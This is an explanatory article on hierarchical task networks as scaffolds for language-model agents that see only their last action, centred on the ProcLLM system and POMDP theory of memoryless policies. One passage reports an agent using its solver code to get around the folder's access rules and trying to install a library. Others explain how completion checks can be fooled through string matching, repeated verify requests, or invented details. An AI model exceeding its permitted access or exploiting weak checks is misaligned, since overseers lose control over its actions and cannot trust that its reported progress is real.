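# Hierarchical task networks as scaffolds for language-model agents that see only their last action

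## Background: task networks and agents with no history

A hierarchical task network (HTN) divides large tasks into subtasks until a person or a program can carry out each one directly. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions, have used HTNs since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have used them to direct a language model's next step during a long job. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) describes the fullest published example, a system from the US Naval Research Laboratory called ProcLLM. The model in ProcLLM sees its own notes and the output of its latest action, but not the output of earlier ones.

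### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn one into an agent, a programmer writes a scaffold, a program that builds the model's prompts, runs its actions and decides what comes next. The scaffold runs in a loop. It assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one decision: instructions, the task, and some record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as reading a file or running code. The scaffold carries out the action, puts the result into the next context, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the job is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

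The model does not change between calls, so anything the agent found at step 12 that matters at step 13 must be in the text of step 13's context. The scaffold's designer must decide how much of the past to include. The simplest choice is to keep the whole transcript of actions and results. A last-action agent's context instead holds the output of its latest action and its notes, a file the agent writes and sees again at every step. ProcLLM also shows the model its previous reply and its last ten commands. From that list the agent can tell that it opened the request file six steps ago, but not what was in the file.

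Unlike an agent with a full transcript, an agent that sees only its last action must decide immediately what is worth keeping from each result, because it will no longer see that result after its next action.

One reason to build an agent this way is to limit how much text it reads. If each action returns 1,000 words, an agent with a full transcript reads about 100,000 words at step 100 alone, and about five million over all 100 steps. A last-action agent with 1,000 words of notes reads about 2,000 words at each step, or 200,000 in all. Every model has a maximum context length, and reading text takes time and costs money, although providers can make rereading cheaper by storing work from earlier calls.

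The other part is a belief that models choose better when they have less to look at. Hsiao and colleagues write it as an inequality, P(a | C′) > P(a | C), where a is a correct action, C is the ordinary context and C′ is a context focused on the current subtask. They assume this and do not measure it. Their experiments add or remove the task network but withhold the transcript in both conditions, so they cannot show whether the same agent would have done better or worse with its full history.

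### Tasks, methods and order

A flat bicycle tyre is enough to introduce the vocabulary. "Mend the puncture" is a compound task, one that nobody can do in a single step. A method is a rule saying how one task divides into an ordered list of subtasks, and two methods would serve here: patch the tube, or swap it for a new one. Each method has a precondition, something that must be true before the method may apply. Patching needs a patch kit in the house and swapping needs a spare tube. With a patch kit in the cupboard, the result might be this:

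```
mend the puncture
    take the tube out
        take the wheel off
        lever the tyre off the rim
        pull the tube free
    find the hole
    glue a patch over the hole
    put the tube, tyre and wheel back
    pump up the tyre
```

The lines with nothing indented beneath them are primitive tasks, which the agent receives without further division. The whole listing is a task tree, the specific tasks and subtasks that an agent is following. The same methods would have produced a different tree if the cupboard had held a spare tube and no patches.

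This tree is totally ordered, so each step has a fixed place in the sequence. A partial order leaves some of the sequence open, so a planner could schedule fetching the pump at any time before the pumping, such as while the glue dries.

A scaffold such as ProcLLM attaches an effect to each task, meaning the written condition that must hold for the task to count as done. For the patch it might read "the tube gives off no bubbles under water". A completion check is the test, by a model or by code, of whether the effect holds. (Writers on classical planning use "effect" differently, for the changes an action makes to the world.)

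A task tree constrains how the work gets done as well as where it ends up. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) illustrates this by contrasting the task of building a house with the goal of having one. Buying a house achieves the goal but does not perform the task. Similarly, no description of the final state could capture a round trip to New York, because the traveller finishes where the trip began. Constraining the method can also keep unwanted steps out of a plan. In another of the paper's examples, a planner needs to get someone to New York who has no driving licence. A planner given only the goal could add driving lessons to the plan so that the person can drive there. An HTN can rule that out by allowing the driving method only for people who already have a licence.

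### From project networks to the SHOP planners

Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace hierarchical task networks to NOAH, Earl Sacerdoti's 1975 planner. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, used the idea to solve a practical problem. Operations researchers had good mathematics for scheduling a project once they had a chart of its jobs and which ones must precede which, but Tate wrote that they drew up the chart in an "intuitive, not well understood, and probably haphazard way". His planner, NONLIN, generated the chart from written descriptions of tasks. In a house-building project, for example, one description expands "decorate" into six jobs, from fastening the plasterboard to painting. Plastering must come before laying the finished flooring, and painting before varnishing the floor, but plastering and pouring the basement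 floor can happen in either order.

Tate also separated conditions by who is responsible for them. The decorator must make sure the plastering is finished before the flooring goes down. Rough plumbing must also be in place, but that is another trade's job, so the planner should not add plumbing work to the decorating plan. NONLIN also improved on NOAH by keeping a record of its choices so that it could return to them. NOAH could not undo its choice of order for two interfering actions, so it could not solve some simple block-stacking problems.

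For its first two decades, HTN planning had working programs but little theory. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, supplied formal definitions and a planning procedure, UMCP, which they proved sound (every plan it returns is correct) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists). An HTN planner repeatedly picks a compound task, chooses a method for it, replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and resolves any conflicts between the steps, until only primitive tasks remain.

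Their complexity results show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists if methods may leave subtasks unordered and call one another without restriction. If all subtasks are totally ordered, the question is decidable, but answering it can still take exponential time or longer in the worst case. ProcLLM, like many simple scaffolds, uses totally ordered lists.

The best-known HTN planners are the SHOP family, which began in 1999. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2003) describes a planner that generates steps in the order in which they will be executed. SHOP2 therefore has a record of the state of the world at every point in its planning and can test a precondition by looking it up. The planner won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) lists later uses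 of SHOP2 in air operations, cyber security and planning synthetic biology experiments, and describes its successor, SHOP3.

The original SHOP did worse at the 2000 competition. Its team wrote the methods and action descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of the problem areas, so SHOP produced wrong plans and the judges disqualified it from both. Nau and colleagues conclude that a proof about the planning algorithm does not protect against errors in the methods and action descriptions people write for it. Georgievski and Aiello also report an argument over whether giving a planner such detailed advice amounted to cheating. Similarly, when a language model succeeds with a hand-written task tree, part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the tree.

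Even the meaning of a precondition took a long time to settle. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must ship an order and also carry out maintenance that temporarily closes its loading bay. The shipping method has the precondition that the bay is open. Under the rules of HDDL, the standard input language for HTN planners, a valid plan may check that the bay is open, close it, ship the order through the closed bay, and reopen it. SHOP2 rejects that plan because it requires the precondition to hold immediately before the method's first action. Oates's formal version of the example has 30 possible orderings of the actions, of which HDDL accepts all 30 and SHOP2's reading accepts 19. The two readings agree when all tasks are totally ordered, since no unrelated action can then come between the check and the method's first action.

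### What a language-model scaffold usually lacks

A classical planner works on a symbolic state, which is a list of the facts that are currently true. It also has a model of each action that lists the facts the action needs, deletes and adds. For example, gluing a patch on a bicycle tube needs "patch in hand" and "hole found", deletes "patch in hand" and "tube leaks", and adds "tube sealed". An action turns state s into (s \ del) ∪ add, which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. With these models, a planner can simulate a plan, find that step five will fail, and go back to try another method before carrying out any step.

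A typical language-model scaffold lacks most of this. In ProcLLM the tasks and effects are English sentences, and the methods have no preconditions. The world is a folder of text and code files, and no model predicts how an action will change them, so the agent acts and then looks at the result. This is convenient because whoever writes a task tree does not have to translate the job into a formal planning language. But a classical planner can derive from its action models that a step will achieve its intended effect, whereas the scaffold has to run a completion check afterwards, and that check may be wrong.

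Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) describe another difference in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. A classical HTN planner breaks work down into single actions. When language-model agents carry out the primitive tasks, each agent chooses its own steps, often by calling a tool and using the result to decide what to do next, so the planner cannot list those steps in advance. The planner also relies on the agents to report the current state of the world, and their reports can be wrong. Daneshi and colleagues keep a symbolic planner on top and have it replan after such failures, which shows that a scaffold can keep at least part of classical planning.

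Planning researchers had already studied systems that act before they have a complete plan. *HTN Acting* (de Silva, 2018) distinguishes HTN planning, which looks ahead at the consequences of each choice, from HTN acting, which divides a task, does the first available step and continues from there. Looking ahead can guarantee that the plan reaches its goal if no action fails and nothing interferes. HTN acting lacks this guarantee but responds faster when the world changes. De Silva's formal system recovers from failure by keeping track of the untried methods for each task and switching to one of them if the chosen method gets stuck. ProcLLM and similar systems do HTN acting in this sense, though they may not have a second method to fall back on.

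### States and observations

A few terms from decision theory help specify exactly what a last-action agent is missing. A state, s, describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next. An observation, o, is what the agent sees of the state. In the bicycle example, the position of the hole is part of the state, and a glance at the limp tube is an observation that does not reveal the hole.

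A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which the agent sees the state. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards:

(S, A, T, R), where T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The transition rule depends only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. An agent that sees the state therefore gains nothing from remembering how that state was reached.

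In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the world works in the same way but the agent receives only observations:

A partially observable Markov decision process is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), where Ω is the set of possible observations and O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

Karl Johan Åström described the general framework of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied POMDP techniques from operations research to the problem of how an agent should choose its actions. A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current observation alone. Such a policy can be as good as any other in a Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent observes the full state, but it can fail badly in a POMDP, because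 two situations that call for different actions may look the same. For example, a cyclist who finds the hole in an inner tube and then puts the tube down to look for glue may have to search for the hole again, which is why cyclists mark it with chalk.

Hsiao and colleagues model ProcLLM's work as an MDP with deterministic transitions, a reward of 1 for success, a small penalty for every other step and a limit on the number of steps. This formulation suits the folder of files as a whole. But the language model sees only part of the folder at a time, so its problem is closer to a POMDP, and the notes have to serve as its memory.

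A task tree tells an agent that sees only its last action which step it has reached and what should come next, which its notes may not. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether that is enough to make the agent finish more of its work correctly. The tree's effect after a mistake is less obvious, since it might help the agent recover or hold it to a plan that no longer fits. It is also unclear whether a person could supervise the agent by reading a written description and completion check for every step, or whether the tree would show orderly progress while the work went wrong.

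## How the scaffold works, step by step

ProcLLM consists of a folder of files, a list of tasks and a short program that calls a language model either to choose the next action or to judge whether the current task is done. The paper's appendices include part of an actual run, a travel booking from Detroit to San Diego.

The booking problem comes from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard set of test problems. It pairs 1,225 travel requests with search tools covering nearly four million records, most of them flights. Agents had to plan whole trips, including meals and sightseeing. Hsiao and colleagues kept only requests with a single destination and asked for a flight out, a flight back and a place to stay. *TravelPlanner* already gave agents a notebook tool, partly to test how well they managed their working memory and partly to keep accumulated search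 results from exceeding the model's context limit.

### The folder and the four actions

Everything the agent works on is a text file or a Python program.

| File | Contents | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user wants this time | Read |
| Problem specification | The rules of the problem and the format of the answer, the same for every request | Read |
| Tools specification | How to call the search tools | Read |
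| Notes | Empty at the start, then whatever the agent writes down | Read, write, append |
| Solver | Python code, for problems that need it | Read, write, append |
| Output | Whatever the solver last printed | Read |
| Answer | Empty at the start, then the agent's final answer | Read, write, append |

The agent has four actions. Read displays a file, write replaces a file's contents, append adds text to the end of a file, and verify requests a check of whether the current task is complete. At each step the model replies in JSON, a text format for structured data, with an observation about the state of the work, a thought about what to do next, and one action.

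None of these actions searches for flights, so the agent writes a Python program in the solver file to do it. The scaffold runs the program after every change and shows the agent its output. In many other systems, the designer lists each tool in the prompt in a standard format and the model fills in the inputs. Hsiao and colleagues preferred code because a program can do more with a tool's results. One of their test problems asks for a dish that the user can make from a list of ingredients. The tools can list the dishes that use a given ingredient and the ingredients in a given dish. A short program can look up every dish for each of the user's ingredients and discard the ones that need something the user lacks. Their other two problems, which involve stacking blocks and moving units around a map, have no tools or solver, so the agent must work out the answer in its notes.

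The solver also gives the agent a way around the folder's access rules. The scaffold refuses any read or write action on a file outside the approved list, but it places no such limit on the solver's code. In one run, the agent wrote code that needed a Python library missing from the machine, then tried to install it from inside the program instead of switching to an available one. Hsiao and colleagues warn that neither prompt instructions nor a task tree is enough to prevent unintended behaviour, and advise anyone repeating the work to run it in a carefully isolated environment.

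The paper is inconsistent about what the read action does. Its main text defines read as copying a file into the notes, but in the prompt and the pseudocode, read only displays the file as the output of the latest command, and the agent has to append anything it wants to keep. In the Detroit run, too, the agent reads the request and then adds the details to its notes as a separate action. One of the tested models repeatedly lost documents by failing to take notes on them, which could not happen if reading saved the text automatically.

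### How the tree stores a task

The task tree is a JSON file with one entry per task. Hsiao and colleagues call each entry a method. The entry for choosing the outbound flight has these fields:

| Field | Content for this task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "choose a departing flight" | The name that other entries use to refer to it |
| Subtasks | "understand flights tool" | What the agent must do first, in order |
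| Effect | The notes give the number and cost of a flight that fits the route, the date and the user's preferences | The condition for the task to count as done |
| Effect files | Notes, problem specification, request | The files that the checking model receives |

An entry divides a task into subtasks and also holds what the scaffold needs to check whether the task is complete, so even a primitive task must have one. For instance, "Understand flights tool" has no subtasks, but it has the effect that the notes describe the tool's inputs and outputs.

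Since the methods have no preconditions, the scaffold uses the first entry whose task name matches. In the published trees every task has exactly one entry, so the scaffold never has to choose between methods. The travel tree has eight tasks:

```
process the user's request
    take notes on the details of the trip
        take notes on the problem specification
    choose a departing flight
        understand the flights tool
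    choose a returning flight
    choose an accommodation
        understand the accommodation tool
```

In the bicycle example, the tube is out once the agent has finished the three steps under "take the tube out". In the travel tree, however, finishing the subtasks does not complete the parent task. Understanding the flights tool prepares the agent to choose a flight, but the agent still has to choose one. Similarly, the effect of the top task is that the answer file contains a correctly formatted solution, but none of its subtasks involves writing to that file. The agent therefore receives each parent as a separate task after finishing its subtasks.

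### The control loop

The scaffold keeps the unfinished tasks in a list and works on whichever is first. In plain words, the algorithm is:

```
expand the first task in the list
repeat up to 100 times:
    stop if the list is empty
    build the context from the files, the latest output and the first task
    ask the model for an action
    if the action is "verify":
        ask a model whether the first task's effect holds
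        save its feedback as the latest output
        if the effect holds:
            remove the task from the list
            expand the task that is now first
    otherwise:
        carry out the read, write or append
        save the result as the latest output
        if the agent changed the solver, run it and save what it prints
```

To expand a task, the scaffold finds its entry and puts the subtasks in front of it in the list. It then does the same for the new first task, and continues until the first task has no subtasks. In the travel problem, the list begins like this:

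```
At the start:
    process request

After expansion:
    notes on specification, notes on trip, departing flight,
    returning flight, accommodation, process request

After the first task passes its check:
    notes on trip, departing flight, returning flight,
    accommodation, process request

After the second task passes:
    understand flights tool, departing flight, returning flight,
    accommodation, process request
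```

The scaffold divides "choose a departing flight" only when that task reaches the front of the list. In a system with several methods per task, waiting would let the program choose a method using what the agent had learned so far. This scaffold has only one method per task, so the tree is the same whether or not it waits. The algorithm also never changes the methods, so the agent finishes a run with the same tree it started with.

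The scaffold checks a task only when the agent decides that the effect holds and chooses verify. If the agent chooses verify too early, the task stays at the front of the list and the agent receives the checker's feedback. The agent may also keep working after the effect holds. If it never chooses verify, the run ends at the step limit with that task still open, however good the work was. Each check, like each read, uses one of the 100 steps.

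Only the step limit restricts how often the agent can ask for a check on the same work. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false pass, in which a completion check accepts a task the agent has not done. If a checker wrongly accepts unfinished work one time in twenty, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that asks ten times without fixing anything will get the work accepted about 40% of the time.

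### Keeping track of finished tasks

The pseudocode in the paper does not match the code in its appendix, and a program that followed the pseudocode literally would get stuck in a loop. The pseudocode puts subtasks in front of their parent and leaves the parent in the list. When the last subtask passes its check, the program removes it, which brings the parent back to the front. The program then finds the same method for the parent as before and puts the finished subtasks back in the list. The agent would take notes on the problem specification, pass the check, and receive the same task again until it ran out of steps.

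With the published trees, the pseudocode would never reach the agent's first action. Its expansion routine calls itself every time it finds an entry for the first task. Since primitive tasks have entries too, the routine would call itself endlessly on the first one it reached.

When a task passes its check, the appendix code adds the task's name to a set called `predicates` and then removes the task from the list. The pseudocode keeps no such record. The appendix does not include the code for expanding tasks, but that code presumably uses the set to skip subtasks the agent has already finished. The Detroit run fits this explanation. After the agent passes the check on "understand flights tool", its next task is the parent, "choose a departing flight".

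If the expansion code looks only at the names in the record, a task that appears twice in a tree will count as finished the second time the agent reaches it. The travel tree avoids this problem because each name appears only once. In a software project where the agent must run the tests after every change, each round of testing would need a different name.

### What the agent sees at each step

Hsiao and colleagues simplify when they warn the agent in the prompt that it will see only the information from its preceding action. The table lists everything in the agent's context at one point in the Detroit run, just after the agent has written a program to search for flights.

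| Part of the context | Contents at this point | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | The four actions, the permitted files, the reply format | The same at every step |
| Notes | The problem specification, the details of the trip, how the flight search works | The whole run |
| The agent's last response | Its observation, its reasoning and the program it wrote | One step |
| The last ten commands | The name of each action and the file it used, such as "Read files/request.txt" | Ten steps |
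| Output of the last command | The new contents of the solver and the search result | One step |
| Current task and effect | Choose a departing flight, and record its number and cost in the notes | The present |

The last response gives the agent a second, weaker form of memory. The instructions ask for a detailed observation that covers what the agent has done so far, so an agent could keep a fact without using its notes by copying it from each response into the next. But it would lose the fact if it omitted it from even one response, whereas text in the notes stays there unless the agent overwrites the file.

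The solver and answer files are also a kind of memory, since they keep whatever the agent last wrote in them. But the agent has to use a step to read them, whereas the notes appear automatically.

The context does not include the rest of the task tree. While choosing the outbound flight, the agent does not see that its next task is to choose a return flight, or that this task belongs to a larger one. It can only infer this from its notes on the problem specification, which mention all three bookings. The prompt also does not show how many of the 100 steps remain.

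Hsiao and colleagues used another prompt to have a model write task trees, and in it they describe the agent's situation with the phrase "observations are Markovian". This is true only if the agent's notes contain everything it still needs from earlier steps.

### The completion check

When the agent chooses verify, the scaffold makes a separate model call. The checking model receives the task's effect, the full text of the effect files, and instructions to break the effect into specific criteria, decide whether the files meet each one, and explain why. Hsiao and colleagues used GPT-4 to help refine this prompt.

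The checking model receives a few files, but not the agent's reasoning, list of commands or latest output. (One formula in the main text includes the latest output, but the pseudocode and code leave it out.) Limiting the check to these files makes the results more consistent and keeps the context short enough for smaller models. It also prevents the agent from swaying the checker with a confident explanation, unless the agent writes that explanation in its notes.

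The code then searches the checker's reply for the exact text "PASS: TRUE". The task passes if that text appears anywhere in the reply and fails otherwise. This is simple but fragile. A reply such as "I cannot answer PASS: TRUE because the date is missing" would count as a pass, while "Pass: true" would count as a failure.

How much a check can establish depends on the effect and the files supplied with it. Checking that the notes contain the user's travel dates only requires comparing two short texts. Checking a plan for unstacking blocks is harder, because the model has to follow the moves to see whether each is legal. In the problem about moving units around a map, the checker sometimes lacks the information it needs. For the task "move group 1", it receives only the notes, but the map is in the request. Unless the agent has copied the map into its notes, the checker can confirm only that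 the notes list some moves, not that those moves follow the map.

These checks decide only when the agent moves on to the next task. Hsiao and colleagues scored the final answers with simulators and test functions written by people, so a false pass during a run does not count as a success in their results.

### Booking the trip from Detroit to San Diego

The table shows the agent's notes through all eight tasks. The published record contains ten commands, from the check that ends the first task to the search program in the fourth, and the agent's next response. The two actions before the first check are inferred from the notes. Everything after the agent reads the search output is what the tree requires, not a record of what happened.

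| Task | Notes before | Actions | Added to the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take notes on the problem specification | Empty | Read the specification, append, verify | The three bookings, the names of the tool files, the answer format |
| 2. Take notes on the trip | The specification | Read the request, append, verify | Detroit to San Diego, 5 to 7 March 2022, one traveller, $3,000 |
| 3. Understand the flights tool | The specification and the trip | Read the tools specification, append, verify | The search function's inputs and output |
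| 4. Choose a departing flight | All of the above | Read the solver, reread the tools specification, write a search program, read its output, append, verify | Flight F3528556, $720 |
| 5. Choose a returning flight | All of the above | Search in the other direction, append, verify | The return flight's number and cost |
| 6. Understand the accommodation tool | All of the above | Read the tools specification, append, verify | The accommodation search's inputs and output |
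| 7. Choose an accommodation | All of the above | Search for places to stay, append, verify | The details of one place |
| 8. Process the user's request | All of the above | Write the answer file, verify | Nothing, since the result goes in the answer file |

The problem specification warns that the accommodation search may return names that do not seem to belong to the right city, and that the agent should use them anyway. In the first task, the agent copies this warning into its notes. Without it, an agent that found an unfamiliar place name in task 7 might reasonably conclude that its search had failed.

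Task 3 passes its check, but the notes are incomplete. They describe what the flight search takes and returns, which is all the effect requires, but not how to load the tool in Python. During task 4 the agent rereads the tools specification, apparently for this reason, and then writes its program. The omission adds only one step, because the specification is still in the folder. The tree for the recipe problem has a similar task, but its effect requires the notes to include the import path, the line a program needs to load the tool.

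The agent's program searches for flights from Detroit to San Diego on 5 March. The scaffold runs it and displays one result: flight F3528556, leaving at 08:33 and costing $720. The agent could append the flight number and price to its notes. Instead it reads the output file, which contains the same result, and plans to take notes afterwards. This wastes a step but does no damage, since the agent will see the result again before taking notes.

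When the agent asks for a check on task 4, the checker receives the notes, the request and the problem specification. It can compare the route, date and price in the notes with what the user wanted. It does not receive the search output, so it cannot verify that the flight exists or detect a plausible flight number that the agent invented.

The return flight should be easier. The notes already explain the search tool, and the solver still contains a working program, so the agent can swap the two cities and change the date to 7 March. That may be why "choose a returning flight" has no subtasks.

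The last check, on the top task, uses only the answer file and the problem specification. The checker can confirm that the answer has two flight numbers and the name of a place to stay, in the right format. It cannot compare them with the request or the agent's notes, so it would miss a flight number that the agent had copied incorrectly. Also, no task in the tree explicitly requires the agent to add up the three costs and compare the total with the $3,000 budget.

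### How people and Gemini wrote the trees

Each tree covers a type of problem rather than a single request. The travel tree does not mention Detroit, for example, and works equally well for a trip from Missoula to Dallas. Its author needs to know how to book a trip, but not where any particular user is going.

The hand-written trees differ in how much of the solution they specify. In the recipe tree, the agent takes notes on the request and the tools, and the rest is left to the top task. The tree for Blocks World, a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, includes a strategy, which is to plan how to put every block on the table before building the new stack. This can waste moves, since some blocks may already be in the right place, but the agent doesn't have to work out which ones can stay.

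The tree for moving units reveals more about how to solve the problem. The agent has to surround a target by placing enough units at three of the locations next to it. The problem generator always starts the units in three sections of the map. The tree has the agent sort its units into three groups, choose a strategy for each group, and then write the moves one group at a time. Whoever wrote the tree evidently knew the structure of the problem. But the problem specification also suggests grouping the units, so an agent without the tree gets part of the same advice.

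The hand-written files contain some unused entries. The Blocks World file has an entry called "solve the user request", but no other entry lists it as a subtask, so the agent never reaches it. The same is true of three of the six entries in the recipe file. These entries are harmless. A subtask whose name did not match any entry would be a more serious mistake, because the scaffold would have no effect to check.

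Hsiao and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write trees for Blocks World and the unit problem. Their prompt contained the problem specification, the agent's actions and files, and two sample entries with blanks in place of the details. In it, they explained that the agent sees only the contents of its last action and needs to take notes often. They also asked Gemini to give every subtask its own entry, use matching names, and list all the files the checker would need. Gemini did not see any particular request, so it was in much the same position as a person writing a general procedure.

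The prompt includes an instruction to number the subtasks backwards, probably because the appendix code takes the next task from the end of its list. But Gemini's published trees and the hand-written ones all number the subtasks forwards. In the Blocks World tree, "formulate plan" is first and "write final plan to answer.txt" is second, the only order that makes sense. The published material contains no explanation of how the scaffold ends up with the right order.

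Gemini's Blocks World tree has eight tasks, compared with the four that the agent can reach in the hand-written tree. It has separate tasks for planning how to clear the blocks, planning how to build the new stack, and writing the answer. The hand-written tree leaves the last two to the top task. Gemini's tree also has the agent move only the misplaced blocks to the table, which saves moves but requires the agent to identify them correctly.

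Its tree for the unit problem fits a last-action agent badly. It divides note-taking into three tasks: read the request, read the problem specification, and write notes. The agent has to ask for a check after each task, and the checker's feedback replaces the text the agent has just read. By the time the agent reaches "write notes", both documents are gone from its context, so it has to read them again. A better tree would have the agent take notes on each document before asking for a check, as the hand-written version does.

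The checks on the two reading tasks do not work either. The effect of "read request" is that the agent has read the request file, but the checker receives only that file, which is the same whether or not the agent has opened it, so the checker can only guess. Despite such flaws, agents with Gemini's trees generally succeeded more often than agents with no tree.

*Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring* covers the harder job of having a model write task networks for a classical planner. Jacopin and Takahashi argue that a single prompt mixes up the problem of dividing the work with the problem of passing data between steps. Their system has a model handle the two in separate passes. ProcLLM's trees contain no instructions for passing data between steps, so the agent has to carry the data in its notes.

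## Theory: why an agent without history must take notes

Hsiao and colleagues write in their prompt for writing task trees that the agent must take frequent notes because its observations are "Markovian." But an agent whose observations were strictly Markovian would need no notes. The confusion comes from applying the word to both the folder of files and the agent's view of it.

### The folder and the agent's view

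The folder has the Markov property because the current contents of its files and the agent's next action determine what the files will contain next. The notes are among these files, so they are part of the state.

An agent that could see the whole state would never need to read a file. In Blocks World, for example, it could write the correct answer in its first step and ask for a check in its second. Reading leaves the folder unchanged and incurs the small penalty that Hsiao and colleagues give every step that does not finish the job. Reading is worthwhile only because the agent sees so little of the folder at a time.

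The agent's view lacks the Markov property. For example, if the agent wrote a draft in the answer file 20 steps ago and opens that file now, the text it sees depends on what it wrote then, which may be missing from its current context.

Hsiao and colleagues also appeal to the Markov property when they calculate the chance that a model produces a particular sequence of actions. They multiply the chances of the separate actions, where Cᵢ is the context at step i:

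P(a₀, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₀ | C₀) × P(a₁ | C₁) × … × P(aₙ | Cₙ)

This is true of any language-model agent, even one whose context is always blank, because the model's only input is its context. The formula describes how the agent chooses, but to choose well, the agent also needs the right information in its context.

### The reading loop

The simplest last-action agent would choose its next action based only on its latest output. This is a memoryless policy. If the agent's latest output is the same in two situations, it must make the same choice in both, or choose with the same probabilities if it chooses at random.

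Hsiao and colleagues saw a failure that looks like this in GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Without a task tree, it would read the request, read the problem specification, read the request again, and continue alternating until it ran out of steps. If the agent saw only its latest output, two rules would be enough to produce this behaviour:

```
request on screen        ->  read the specification
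specification on screen  ->  read the request
```

After reading the request, the agent still needs the rules of the problem, so it opens them, but then it needs the request again and goes back. Each action is reasonable by itself, but each leads to the other. After 100 steps, the agent has read each document 50 times and the folder is unchanged.

Now suppose the agent also has a notes file that is always on screen. Its choice can then depend on both the latest output and the notes:

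| Latest output | Notes contain | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Append the details of the request |
| Updated notes | Request | Read the specification |
| Specification | Request | Append the rules |
| Updated notes | Request and specification | Start solving the problem |

In the third row the specification is on screen, as in the loop, but the agent no longer has a reason to go back to the request. Each new note puts the agent in a new situation, whereas reading alone can return it to an old one. Other models, including Nemotron, Codestral and Llama, followed this sequence of reading and appending without needing a tree.

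However, the real agent could also see its previous response and its last ten commands. When it chose its third action, the command list showed that it had already read both documents, and the empty notes section showed that it had saved neither. It therefore had enough information to escape the loop. It would have avoided the loop entirely by following the prompt's instruction to take notes after every read. Following that instruction requires no memory, since the document is still on screen when the agent needs to copy it.

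The missing history explains why skipping the notes is so damaging, but not why GPT-oss-120b skipped them. Its training may have accustomed it to full transcripts, in which a document stays visible after the first reading, but Hsiao and colleagues did not test this. They report that adding "and have notes on the request and problem specification" to the agent's goal helps, although they doubt that this would work for problems with many goals. The longer goal restores none of the missing history, so its success suggests that the model's habits were at least partly to blame. It also suggests that some of the benefit of a task tree may come simply from reminding the agent to take notes.

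Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which should eventually break a loop like this one. If an agent had a 5% chance of taking a note at each step, only 0.6% of runs would reach 100 steps without one, and with a 1% chance, 37% would. A model that regularly loops until the limit must therefore be very unlikely to take a note at any given step.

### What memoryless policies can and cannot do

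Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), used an example with two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B, to show how badly a memoryless policy can do. In the first state, B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while A gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped.

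Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the total for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Agent | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Can see which room it is in | R / (1 − γ) | 10 |
| Always presses the same button, at best | R − γR / (1 − γ) | −8 |
| Tosses a coin every time, on average | 0 | 0 |
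| Alternates between the buttons, at worst | −R + γR / (1 − γ) | 8 |

An agent that always presses the same button can win at most once. It then stays in the room where that button is wrong and loses R at every step. In total, it earns 2γR / (1 − γ) less than an agent that can see the room. This gap is 18 here and grows without limit as R grows. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. They also show that the best random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed one, but still arbitrarily worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state.

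The alternating agent does nearly as well as the one that can see. It only has to remember which button it pressed last, which takes one bit of memory.

These are worst cases, and a memoryless policy can also do well. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, studied a simulated robot crossing a nine-by-six grid with obstacles. The robot sees only the eight squares around it, so three different places look the same. It should go north from one, south from another, and either way from the third, but a memoryless robot has to choose one direction for all three. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that the best memoryless policy for this grid takes 416 steps in total, summed over every starting square. A robot that knows its exact position needs 404, so the lack of memory adds only 3%.

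At the other extreme, Kaelbling (1996) describes a robot that would take an infinite number of steps on average to reach a printer under any fixed memoryless policy. The loss depends on whether situations that look alike call for different actions and whether the agent can recover from a wrong choice, which it never does in the reading loop.

Even when a good memoryless policy exists, it may be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) credit Littman (1994) with showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether any fixed policy can meet a given performance target. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Vlassis and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least that difficult, when the policy may choose at random. In the grid, Crook and Hayes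 ran Q-learning, a standard learning method, 100 times for a million steps each. In 19 runs the final policy failed to reach the goal from at least one starting square, and no run ever found the 416-step policy. Methods that spread credit for success over a longer series of actions did find it.

### Notes as external memory

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) studies agents that store information outside themselves, as a person does by writing a shopping list or leaving a book by the door. Such an agent still chooses its actions based only on what it currently sees, but it sees some memory bits as well as the world, and it can act to change those bits. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for this enlarged problem is also the best possible behaviour in the original one.

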